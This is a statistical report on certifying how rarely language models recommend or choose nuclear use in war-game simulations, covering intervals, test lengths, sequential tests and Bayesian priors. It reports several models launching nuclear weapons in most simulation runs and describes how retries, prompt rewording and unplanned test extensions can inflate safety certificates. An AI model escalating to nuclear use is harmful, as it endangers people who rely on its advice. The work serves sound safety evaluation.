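When there are a few events, the methods produce more similar intervals as the numbers of events and trials rise. The next table gives two-sided intervals for Gemini's one strategic war, the two strategic wars that GPT-5.2 reached by accident, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's five launches in the Japanese version of Touchent's balanced scenario.

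| Count | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 14 | −6.3% to 20.6% | 1.3% to 31.5% | 0.2% to 33.9% |
| 2 of 14 | −4.0% to 32.6% | 4.0% to 39.9% | 1.8% to 42.8% |
| 5 of 30 | 3.3% to 30.0% | 7.3% to 33.6% | 5.6% to 34.7% |

### How often each method is right

Narrower intervals are better only if they still contain the true rate as often as they should. Their coverage at a given true rate is the total binomial probability of the counts whose intervals contain that rate. With 14 trials there are only 15 possible counts, so the calculation can be done by hand. The two-sided 95% intervals have the following coverage.

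| True rate | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.1% | 86.9% | 99.2% |
| 5% | 51.2% | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 76.2% | 95.6% | 99.1% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 98.8% |

The Clopper-Pearson interval always has at least 95% coverage, whatever the rate and the number of trials. It usually has more, partly because counts are whole numbers, so the probability of error at each end can take only certain values and is often below the 2.5% allowed. Coverage is also higher at low rates because the interval can miss in only one direction. In 14 trials, even a count of zero gives an upper end of 23.2%, so if the true rate is below that, the interval can miss only by starting too high, and the 2.5% error allowed at the upper end goes unused. Brown and colleagues call the method "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless coverage must never fall below the stated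 level.

The coverage of Wilson's interval is much closer to 95% on average. Brown and colleagues find that in large samples its coverage never drops below about 92% when the expected number of events is at least one, compared with a minimum of 86% for the textbook interval.

Wilson's interval is less reliable closer to zero, as the first row of the table shows. After one nuclear choice in 14 trials, the interval starts at 1.3%. A model with a true rate of 1% has a 13% chance of making at least one nuclear choice in 14 trials, and whenever it does, the interval excludes the true rate. In large samples, coverage is lowest at a true rate of about 0.18/n, where Brown and colleagues calculate it to be 83.8%. They suggest replacing the lower end for a single event with 0.051/n, which for Gemini would be 0.4% instead of 1.3%. These errors all overstate the danger, so they matter less to someone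 worried about missing it.

The one-sided Wilson bound errs in the other direction. At zero events it is about 2.7/n, lower than the exact 3/n. After 0 nuclear choices in 14 trials, a tester using Wilson's method would declare the rate to be at most 16.2%. But a model whose true rate is just above 16.2% has a probability of (1 − 0.162)^14, or 8.4%, of making no nuclear choice in 14 trials. The tester would therefore make a false declaration about such a model 8.4% of the time, after promising at most 5%. This error rate is 7.5% for 30 trials and approaches e^(−2.706), or 6.7%, as the number of trials grows. The one-sided "95%" bound thus has a coverage of only about 92% to 93% for true rates just above it.

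Brown and colleagues base their recommendations on two-sided intervals and warn that one-sided intervals behave differently. A binomial distribution near zero is lopsided, since counts can't go below zero but can go far above the average. The resulting errors partly offset each other in a two-sided interval, but not in a one-sided bound. Wilson's good reputation therefore doesn't justify using it for an upper bound alone.

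### Which interval to use

The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is the right choice for certification, where someone will rely on the claim that a model's rate is below some figure. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage cannot fall below the stated level. The usual objection, that exact intervals are wider than necessary, doesn't apply to this bound when the count is zero. The calculation that showed Wilson's shortfall applies to any method that reports an upper bound below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after zero nuclear choices in n simulations. If the true rate were between the reported bound and the exact one, zero nuclear choices would occur more than 5% of the time, and the reported bound would be wrong each time. The exact one-sided bound at zero is therefore the lowest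 that a 95% guarantee allows.

When the count is above zero and the tester wants both ends of the interval, there is a less conservative alternative to Clopper and Pearson's method, which combines two one-sided tests. *On Small-Sample Confidence Intervals for Parameters in Discrete Distributions* (Agresti and Min, 2001) shows that the interval can be based on a single two-sided test instead. The interval still has at least 95% coverage overall, but it no longer limits the error at each end to 2.5%, so its upper end shouldn't serve as a 97.5% bound in a safety claim.

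Wilson's two-sided interval is better for description, such as in a chart that compares many models and conditions. Few readers of such a chart will base a decision on one interval, and real differences are harder to see if every interval is too wide. For 40 trials or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one of similar width. Touchent's cells have 30 runs each, so Wilson's method would suit them well. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 12 launches in 30 runs of the dominant scenario in English would get an interval of 24.6% to 57.7%, which is entirely above the 0% to 11.4% for its 0 of 30 in Japanese.

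For more than 40 trials, Brown and colleagues prefer the Agresti-Coull interval because it is easy to remember. It adds two events and two non-events to the data, then applies the textbook formula. This works well for moderate shares but is a poor choice for counts of zero. With no events, the upper end is about 4.8/n for large n, higher than any figure in the table of zero counts. For 0 of 120 it is 3.8%, compared with 3.0% for the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval.

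A tester should report x and n, the method used, and whether the bound is one-sided. Readers can then compute any other interval from x and n.

### Does Claude have a firm limit?

Payne argues that Claude's "bright line" against strategic nuclear war must be learned, because both rival models were willing to cross it. But only Gemini crossed it by deliberate choice, so the comparison to test is 0 of 14 for Claude against 1 of 14 for Gemini.

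Fisher's exact test is the standard way to compare two small counts. Here it assumes that Claude and Gemini choose strategic war at the same rate, and takes as given that their 28 player-games contain exactly one such choice. That choice is equally likely to fall in any of the 28, and 14 of them are Gemini's, so the chance that it falls to Gemini is one half. The two-sided test also counts the equally large gap that would arise if Claude had made the choice, which gives a p-value of 1 and therefore no evidence of a difference.

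Claude and Gemini each had 14 player-games, and Claude chose strategic war in none of them. Gemini would have needed to choose it in at least five for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05, since four would give 0.098 and five 0.041.

Counting the trials differently does not make the comparison more informative. Claude made about 190 choices of action in the tournament and Gemini about 180, so if both had the same rate, a single event would have a 49% chance of being Gemini's. Jensen and colleagues' benchmark has the same problem despite its much larger number of trials. Claude never chose nuclear use in 29,580 responses, and GPT-5.2 chose it perhaps once or twice. If the two models had the same rate, the chance that GPT-5.2 made all the nuclear choices would be 50% if there was one and 25% if there were two. When events are this rare, the comparison depends almost entirely on how many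 there are, and more trials without one add very little.

Player-games in which nobody comes near strategic war arguably don't test a model's limit. Claude reached a strategic threat or higher in nine player-games, none of which reached strategic war. Gemini did so in four, one of which reached strategic war. If both models were equally likely to escalate from that level to strategic war, the probability that the single case would be Gemini's is 4/13, or 31%. Counting only these nine player-games, the upper bound on Claude's rate is 28.3%.

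Payne's evidence also includes Claude's explanations. Claude chose exactly 850, the strategic threat, ten times, and once explained that the threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons." This shows that Claude recognized the line between threatening to use strategic weapons and using them, and gave a reason for not crossing it. But Claude wrote this to justify a choice that stopped short of the line, and a model that crosses it in one game out of ten could write the same thing in the other nine. Payne adds that the distinction appears nowhere in Claude's training data as an explicit rule, but outsiders can't check this.

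## How many runs are needed to certify a rate below a target

To certify a model, a tester needs a target rate, p0, and the number of runs that could show the model's rate is below it. The calculations here again assume independent runs. When many runs share a scenario, adding runs does not make up for having too few scenarios.

### Tests that permit no nuclear choices

The simplest test passes a model if it makes no nuclear choice in n runs. The error to guard against is a false pass, in which a model with a rate of p0 or more gets through. A false pass is most likely when the rate is exactly p0, and its probability is then (1 − p0)^n. The tester must keep this at or below α, the permitted error, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence:

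(1 − p0)^n ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p0), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p0).

For a target of 1% at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.01005, or 298.07, so the test needs 299 runs. For small targets, n is close to 3/p0, which is the rule of three solved for n. The table also includes longer tests that permit one or two nuclear choices.

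| Target rate | None permitted, 95% | None permitted, 99% | One permitted, 95% | Two permitted, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 46 | 61 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 4,743,863 | 6,295,792 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more runs, while lowering the target rate tenfold requires ten times as many.

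Touchent's cells of 30 runs are just large enough to certify a rate below 10%. Claude's 29,580 responses in the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues are 376 too few to certify a rate below 0.01%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) checked eight widely used safety test suites against the same thresholds. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to certify a rate below 1%, but the largest has 2,100, so none can certify a rate below 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of exactly 0.1% would give no harmful answers on AdvBench, a suite of 520 prompts, 59% of the time.

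### Tests that permit one or two

A test that permits one nuclear choice must be long enough that a model at the target rate seldom makes fewer than two:

(1 − p0)^n + n p0 (1 − p0)^(n−1) ≤ α.

For a 1% target at 95% confidence, a test that permits one event takes 473 runs. A test that permits two takes 628, which is found by adding the binomial probability of exactly two events to the left-hand side. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents in simulated environments, lists similar plans for a 5% target at 90% confidence. They require 45 episodes if no failures are permitted, 77 if one is, 105 if two are and 132 if three are.

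For a given target and confidence level, all of these plans put the same cap on the chance that a model with a rate above the target passes. The longer plans are less likely than the shortest test to fail a model whose rate is below the target.

### How often a good model fails

Suppose a model's true rate is 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% target. Its chance of completing 299 runs without a nuclear choice is 0.999^299, or 74%, so it would fail the shortest test about one time in four. The table gives the chance of passing each of the three tests for a 1% target at 95% confidence.

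| True rate | None in 299 runs | At most one in 473 | At most two in 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

To pass the 299-run test nine times in ten, a model needs a rate of about 0.035% or lower, 28 times below the target. The test that permits one nuclear choice lowers this factor to about 9, and the one that permits two lowers it to about 6. A tester who expects a model's rate to be only a few times below the target should plan a longer test from the start.

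*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) gives an example, using a system that tracks changes in long documents. Each trial was a window of about 43,700 events, and the system had to read every event correctly. Lee wanted to show with 95% confidence that the system succeeds in at least 99% of windows. It succeeded in all 299 windows of the first test. On a new machine with new windows, it succeeded in 298 of 299, which was too few to show this. Lee then planned a separate test of 473 windows, enough to allow one failure, and the system passed with exactly one.

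Lee did not find the cause of the failure in the second test, but chance alone could explain why the result changed. The three tests had two failures in 1,071 windows, or about 0.2%, and a system with that failure rate passes a 299-run test only 55% of the time.

### Retries and rewording

Lee reports all three tests separately. If a developer reported only the passes, readers could not judge them, because each further attempt is another chance of a false pass. Suppose a model's rate is exactly at the target, and the developer rewords the prompt after each failure and tries again, for up to five attempts in total. If the rewording does not affect the rate, the chance that at least one attempt passes is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%.

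Rewording the prompt may also change the rate itself. In the dominant scenario, Touchent added a sentence to Claude Sonnet's English prompt telling it to do all its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose from 40% to 93%. Removing such a sentence would lower the true rate, but the certificate would then cover only prompts without it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of models that convert text into numerical form for tasks such as search, uses the term "prompt hacking" for reporting only a favorable prompt. It found that most models' published scores were above the median for plausible prompts. Prompt hacking may be unintentional, as when developers report the prompt that worked best during development.

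A tester who wants to permit five attempts can give each a 1% chance of a false pass, which keeps the total chance at or below 5%. Certifying a rate below 1% then takes 459 runs per attempt instead of 299. Alternatively, the tester can run all five wordings 299 times each and certify the model only if every wording passes. This needs no correction, because a wording with a rate of 1% or more passes its test less than 5% of the time, and the model can't be certified unless that wording passes.

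### Extending a test after a bad result

Suppose a tester plans 299 runs, sees one nuclear choice, and continues to 473 because one is acceptable in a test of that length. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of a false pass, but the combination has more. At a rate of exactly 1%, the model has a 5.0% chance of no nuclear choices in the first 299 runs. It has a 15.0% chance of exactly one, and a 17.4% chance of then making none in the next 174. The total is

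0.050 + 0.150 × 0.174 = 0.076,

so the false-pass rate is 7.6%. If the tester is also willing to continue to 628 runs after a second nuclear choice, it rises to 9.3%. With no limit on extensions, a model exactly at the target would eventually pass with certainty, because its observed share would at some point drift low enough.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies how to certify AI agents from records with no dangerous successes. It warns that testers must recalculate the error rate for the combined rule if they choose the acceptance rule after seeing responses, or if the rule can certify an agent despite a dangerous success.

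The recalculation is easy if the tester plans the extension in advance. Under one valid plan for a 1% target, a model passes if it makes no nuclear choice in 368 runs. If it makes exactly one, the test continues to 497 runs, and the model passes if it makes no more. The chance of a false pass is 2.5% at each stage. A model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time, the same as with the 473-run test, but the test takes only about 400 runs on average.

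Stopping a test early is harmless if doing so can only make the model fail. When a test permits no nuclear choices, the first one decides the result, and more runs would only help estimate the rate. Kaur wants developers to publicly register their target rates, sampling strategy and decision criteria before they decide on deployment. For nuclear choices, developers should also register what happens after a failure and how many wordings they may try.

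### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the tester look at the results after every run. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains such methods through betting. A gambler bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it. If the game is fair and the gambler starts with $1 and cannot go into debt, the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays.

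For a model on trial, the hypothesis is that its rate equals the target, p0. The gambler bets that the rate is some lower value, p1. After n runs with x nuclear choices, the winnings are

Λ = (p1/p0)^x × ((1 − p1)/(1 − p0))^(n−x).

The likelihood ratio Λ is the probability of the record at rate p1 divided by its probability at rate p0. If the true rate is p0, the average factor by which a run multiplies Λ is p0 × (p1/p0) + (1 − p0) × (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = 1. At rates above p0, the average factor is below 1. A tester who passes the model as soon as Λ reaches 20 will therefore pass it at most 5% of the time if its true rate is p0 or higher.

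With p0 at 1% and p1 at 0.1%, each run without a nuclear choice multiplies Λ by about 1.009, and each nuclear choice divides it by 10. A model that makes no nuclear choices passes after 332 runs, and each nuclear choice adds about 255 runs to that number. A model with a true rate of 0.1% always passes eventually, after about 445 runs on average.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds a lower limit at which the model fails. If that limit is 0.1, a model with a rate of 0.1% has at most a 10% chance of failing. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the test to AI agents and cites the classical result that no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average when the true rate is one of the two being compared. In its example, a tester checks whether an agent's success rate is still 90% or has dropped to 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109. Wald's needs about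 52 on average if the rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%.

A sequential test saves no runs when certifying that an event is rare in a good model, because no valid 95% test for a 1% target can pass a model before run 299. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a similar minimum for tasks with several steps, which holds even if the tester adapts the test to earlier results. A sequential test can still save runs on bad models, and it lets the tester continue after a nuclear choice without invalidating the guarantee.

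*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value with the stated probability. An analyst can therefore check the interval after every observation and stop at any time. An ordinary 95% interval is reliable only at a sample size fixed in advance, so, as *Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out, an analyst can't keep recomputing it and stop when it looks good.

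The choice of confidence sequence matters greatly for rare events. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) certifies a model's error rate with a sequence whose margin after n responses is

√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the permitted error. With δ at 0.05 and no errors, this margin does not fall to 1% until about 32,300 responses, more than 100 times the minimum of 299. The formula has to work for every error rate, including rates near 50%, where counts vary most, so it takes no advantage of how little they vary near zero.

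The betting method gives a much better sequence. The tester can divide the stake evenly among all rates from 0 to 1 instead of betting on a single rate p1. With no nuclear choices in n runs, the winnings against any candidate rate p are 1/((n + 1)(1 − p)^n), and the tester rules out p once the winnings reach 20. This rules out a rate of 1% after 984 runs. That is about three times as many runs as with a bet on 0.1%, but the tester gets a valid upper bound at every stage without having to guess the model's rate.

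### Several models or conditions

A confidence level applies to each bound separately, so an agency that gives 20 models a 299-run test will pass one of them on average even if every model has a rate of exactly 1%. The chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error equally among the m claims. The required number of runs for each becomes

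n ≥ ln(α/m) / ln(1 − p0).

The number of runs needed per condition rises slowly with the number of conditions, m, because m is inside the logarithm. For a 10% target, one condition requires 29 runs, 14 conditions require 54 runs each, and 108 conditions require 73 each. The correction is valid even if the results of different conditions depend on one another.

Fourteen of Touchent's 108 cells have no launches in 30 runs, which gives each cell on its own a 95% upper bound of 9.5%. For a joint 95% statement about all 14, the error probability for each cell must be 0.05/14, which raises each bound to 1 − (0.05/14)^(1/30), or 17%. This assumes that the 14 cells were chosen before anyone saw the results. A reader who picks them because they contain no launches should divide 0.05 by 108 instead, which raises the bound to 23%.

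Jensen and colleagues compare models, countries and wordings using a refinement, the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which applies the full correction to the strongest result and progressively milder ones to the rest. It would not help with Touchent's 14 cells, because their records are identical and all would have to meet the strictest standard.

No correction is necessary if the model must pass in every condition to receive a certificate, as with the five wordings above, but good models are then more likely to fail. A model with a rate of 0.1% in each of 14 conditions has a 1.5% chance of passing all 14 tests if each test has 299 runs and allows no nuclear choices. Its chance rises to about 30% with 473 runs and one nuclear choice allowed per condition, and to 69% with 628 runs and two allowed.

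Showing that one model is safer than another takes far more runs than certifying that either one's rate is below a target. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts per model.

### Where a target could come from

A target of 1% or 0.1% is arbitrary unless it is based on how people will use the model. The most direct way to set a target is to divide the number of tolerable events by the expected number of uses. If a ministry expects to ask a model 10,000 crisis questions a year and could tolerate one recommendation of nuclear use per decade, the target is 1 in 100,000. Certifying a rate below that target at 95% confidence takes 299,572 runs without such a recommendation, about ten times Claude's record in the benchmark.

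The ministry might instead limit the chance of even one recommendation while the model is in service. To keep that chance below q in N uses, it needs a target rate of about q/N per use and therefore about 3N/q test runs. For a 1% chance, that is about 300 test runs per use, so a model that will answer a thousand questions would need about 300,000 runs. That many may be reasonable for short automated prompts but not for games of 20 turns.

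Both calculations assume that each use starts from scratch. When an event requires several steps, the risk grows faster if progress carries over from one attempt to the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and fails ten test attempts at each. They calculate, at 97.5% confidence, how many attempts the agent could make in use before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. The result is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. A model that advises a government throughout one crisis is closer to the second case, because each escalation usually remains in place when the model declines the next one.

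The confidence level needs a justification too. Kaur derives the required strength of evidence from how much worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. A regulator who considers it 100 times worse, and who begins with even odds that the model is unsafe, needs evidence that shifts those odds by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097.

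### The limits on accidental detonation

The United States has numerical limits for a different nuclear risk, the accidental detonation of its own weapons. NTI's *Safe, Secure, Reliable Nuclear Weapons* calls them the Walske criteria, after the nuclear expert Carl Walske. The table lists the main warhead limits in the US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), with the number of failure-free trials that would certify each at 95% confidence.

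| Situation | Highest permitted probability | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation before launch | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime | About 3 billion |
| Accident or other abnormal conditions before launch | 1 in a million per accident or exposure | About 3 million |
| Explosive set off at a single point | 1 in a million for a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | About 3 million |
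| After launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same calculation for computer programs. Claude's record would have to be about 100 times longer to certify a rate below one in a million, and about 100,000 times longer to certify one below one in a billion.

Weapon designers support these figures with the weapon's design rather than with millions of test detonations. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a barrier that keeps stray electrical energy away from the parts that set off the weapon. Two independent switches each let energy through only after receiving a unique signal, and another component fails early in a fire or crash, leaving the weapon inoperable. Claims about very small rates for language models would likewise need evidence beyond repeated runs.

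The criteria give a sense of scale but are not a standard for advice. They limit the chance that a weapon malfunctions, per warhead lifetime or per accident. A model's rate is instead measured per answer, and people can reject an answer. A single system might give thousands of answers in one warhead's lifetime, so equal numbers would not mean equal risk. The criteria also leave out deliberate decisions, which a recommendation could influence. The Department of Defense requires measures to prevent deliberate unauthorized launches, but the manual's numerical limits do not cover them.

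No government appears to have published a numerical limit on how often a model may recommend nuclear use. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of the decision, but that promise does not limit how often a model may advise them to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues do not propose a limit either, and they leave open how consistent a model's answers would have to be. For now, anyone who certifies a model has to choose the target and justify it.

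## How the choice of prior decides the answer when nothing happened

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in the 30 Japanese runs of Touchent's dominant scenario. An official may ask how likely it is that the model's true launch rate is below 1%. To calculate this with Bayes' theorem, the tester must first choose a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before the runs. Most reasonable priors give nearly the same answer when a test has many launches, but after 30 runs with none, the probability ranges from 27% to 98% across common priors.

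### Updating a beta prior

Testers usually pick the prior from the beta family, which also supplies the ends of the Clopper-Pearson interval. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to

p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1),

and its mean is a/(a + b). To update it, the tester multiplies the density at each rate by the probability of the results at that rate, then rescales so that the total is 1. The probability of n clean runs (runs without a nuclear choice) is (1 − p)^n, so the new density is proportional to

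p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b+n−1).

If none of n decisions is nuclear, a Beta(a, b) prior gives a Beta(a, b + n) posterior. If x of them are nuclear, the posterior is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). The prior therefore works like an earlier, imaginary test in which a decisions were nuclear and b were not.

Clean runs add to b and leave a unchanged, so after n of them the posterior mean is a/(a + b + n), which is close to a/n when n is much larger than a + b. Halving a then about halves the estimate, however long the test runs. After Claude Sonnet 4.5's 29,580 clean responses in the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues, a prior with a = b = 1 gives a mean rate of one in 29,582, and one with a = b = 1/2 gives one in 59,162. When the count is well above zero, the same two priors give nearly equal estimates, such as 40.6% and 40.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6's 12 launches in 30 English runs.

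The gap persists because n clean runs can't separate rates far below 1/n. A model with a rate of one in a thousand has a 97% chance of getting through 30 runs without a nuclear choice, and a model with a rate of one in a million has a 99.997% chance. A clean record barely favors the lower rate, so the relative weights of the two rates after the test are about what the tester assigned before it.

### Standard priors applied to 0 of 30

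The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It is also called the Bayes-Laplace prior, because Thomas Bayes argued for it in a paper published in 1763 and Laplace used it in 1774. According to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, Bayes seems to have doubted the choice. After 30 clean runs, the posterior is Beta(1, 31), and the probability that the rate exceeds r is (1 − r)^31. This is also the chance of 31 clean runs at rate r, so the 95% upper bound is 9.2%, the same as the exact confidence bound after 31 clean runs. The exact confidence bound after 30 clean runs is 9.5%.

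A prior that treats all rates as equally likely on one scale favors some rates over others on another scale. Suppose a trial is a game of 16 turns. A tester who considers all rates per game equally likely gives a 10% chance that the game rate is below 10%. A tester who considers all rates per turn equally likely gives this a 0.66% chance, because the rate per turn would have to be below 0.66%. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing a prior that, for a given test, leads to the same conclusions on either scale. For a binomial count, the rule gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), a U-shaped prior whose density is highest near 0 and 1.

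Haldane's prior, Beta(0, 0), goes further and corresponds to no earlier decisions of either kind. It gives no valid posterior when the count is zero. After 30 runs without a launch, the density is proportional to (1 − p)^29/p, which is close to 1/p when p is near zero. The area under 1/p is the same between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and the same again for every further tenfold step toward zero. There are infinitely many such steps, so the total area is infinite and the density cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. The posterior becomes valid once the runs include at least one launch and at least one decision not to launch.

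A tester can make a log-uniform prior usable by choosing a smallest possible rate. The prior then gives equal weight to each factor of ten between that rate and 1. If the smallest rate is one in a billion, there is a 95% chance after 30 clean runs that the true rate is below 1%. That chance falls to 83% if the smallest rate is one in 10,000, and the 30 runs provide almost no evidence about which smallest rate is right.

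None of these priors can lead to the conclusion that a model never launches, because they all give zero probability to a rate of exactly zero. According to *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2024), Jeffreys saw more than a century ago that a clean record might call for a lump of prior probability at zero. Suppose a tester gives half the weight to "never" and spreads the other half uniformly over the possible rates. Thirty clean runs are certain if the model never launches, but their average probability under the uniform prior is only 1 in 31. The odds on "never" therefore rise from 1:1 to 31:1, a probability of about 97%.

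| Prior | Chance of a rate below 1% before the runs | The same chance after 30 clean runs | Mean rate afterwards | 95% bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 27% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Jeffreys | 6% | 56% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Log-uniform from one in a billion | 78% | 95% | 0.19% | 1.1% |
| Half "never", half uniform | 50.5% | 98% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Haldane | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

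The values in the third column depend largely on those in the second. Before the first run, a tester with the log-uniform prior was already 78% sure that the rate was below 1%. Reporting only the final 95% gives the impression that most of that confidence came from the test.

The 97% for "never" has a different weakness. It depends on how much probability the alternative gives to seeing no nuclear choices, and the uniform alternative gives this very little because it puts so much weight on high rates. With the Jeffreys prior as the alternative, the figure is 91%. "Never" is also a strong claim about a language model, which gives almost any piece of text some probability. Its rate of nuclear choices can be exactly zero only if something removes the unlikely options, as the software that picks the text often does.

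### Informative priors from other models

A tester who dislikes these conventions can build a prior from evidence. The eight models in the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues are an obvious source. Their rates of nuclear use are 0%, less than 0.01%, 0.65%, 0.74%, 0.75%, 0.89%, 0.98% and 1.93%. Taking the second as 0.005%, the mean m is 0.74% and the standard deviation s is 0.61 percentage points. The beta distribution with the same mean and spread satisfies

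a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1 and a = m(a + b),

which gives roughly Beta(1.5, 196). This prior is worth about 200 imaginary runs, so 30 real ones change little. They lower the mean from 0.76% to 0.66% and the 95% bound from 2.0% to 1.7%. The chance of a rate below 1% rises from 73% to 79%.

The result assumes that Touchent's simulations resemble the benchmark, though it looks more reasonable than the uniform prior's 9.2%. The three models tested in both studies chose nuclear use much more often in Touchent's simulations. GPT-5.2 almost never chose it in the benchmark but launched in 93% to 100% of runs in each of Touchent's cells. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose it in 0.75% of benchmark responses and launched in 83% to 100% of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 1.93% of responses and launched in every run of 10 of its 12 cells, with rates of 53% and 13% in the other two. Beta(1.5, 196) puts the probability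 of a rate above 10% at less than 1 in 100 million, yet 91 of Touchent's 108 cells exceed that rate. The prior fails even for the model and language of the original example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 5 of its 30 Japanese runs when the scenario was balanced instead of dominant, and the prior gives five or more launches a probability of about 1 in 13,000.

A prior concentrated on the wrong rates also takes many runs to correct. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of the dominant scenario. Updating Beta(1.5, 196) with those runs gives a mean rate of 14% and practically no chance of a rate above 25%, while updating the uniform prior gives a mean of 97%.

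Fitting a prior to Touchent's own launch rates by the same method leads to a stranger result. Their mean is 74%, but they cluster at the extremes, and the fit is about Beta(0.25, 0.09). After 30 clean runs, this prior gives a mean rate of 0.8%, a 95% bound of 4.0% and a 77% chance of a rate below 1%. A tester who started from an average of 74% thus ends with a lower estimate than one who started from the uniform prior's 50%. The estimate depends on a, which is 0.25 for one tester and 1 for the other, and the average before the test hardly matters. In plain terms, if most models either always launch or never do, 30 runs without a launch are strong evidence of the second kind. (The 108 rates include the clean cell itself, but leaving it out barely changes the fit.)

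As a safeguard, a tester can mix an informative prior with a vague one, for example by giving 90% of the weight to Beta(1.5, 196) and 10% to the uniform prior. If the model then launches in all 30 of 30 runs, practically all the weight moves to the uniform prior, and the mean becomes 97%. After 30 runs without a launch, though, the 95% bound is still 1.7%, because that result is far more probable under the informative prior. The mixture therefore protects the tester if launches appear but adds almost no caution when there are none. A low bound still depends on the benchmark being a fair guide to the new scenario.

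The benchmark also gives a fairer alternative to "never" than the uniform prior does. If half the prior weight is on "never" and half on Beta(1.5, 196), 30 runs without a nuclear choice raise the probability of "never" from 50% to only 55%, because a model with a typical benchmark rate would probably make no nuclear choices in 30 runs either.

### Candid or conservative

Statisticians have long disagreed about which prior to use when no events have been observed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the standard "noninformative" priors are in fact informative. After 10 trials without an event, the 95% upper bound ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which symmetric prior Beta(a, a), with a between 0 and 1, is used. These priors also put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is absurd for most rare harms.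 They would rather have analysts choose a prior that reflects what is known about the rate and accept the resulting answer.

Their main example is a contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on scans. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, or 0.15%. A new one has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues suppose that an expert expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure that its risk is below 0.75%, five times the old agent's risk. The beta distribution that fits these two judgments is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After updating on the 167 patients, the distribution has a mean of 0.022% and a 95% upper bound of 0.11%, so the new agent looks several times safer than the old one.

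The expert supplied only two numbers, and the choice of a beta distribution determined the rest of the prior, including a value of *a* close to zero. Beta(0.042, 27.96) gives more than half its weight to risks below one in 500 million, a belief the expert never expressed and might well reject. Winkler and colleagues vary the strength of the prior from 1 imaginary patient to 5,000, and the bound never exceeds 0.4%, but all these priors have the old agent's risk as their mean.

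Their complaint about rates above 50% is also weaker for language models than for drugs. The launch rate is above 50% in 81 of Touchent's 108 cells, though before 2026 many people might have called it absurd to expect a commercial model to launch nuclear weapons in most runs of a simulation.

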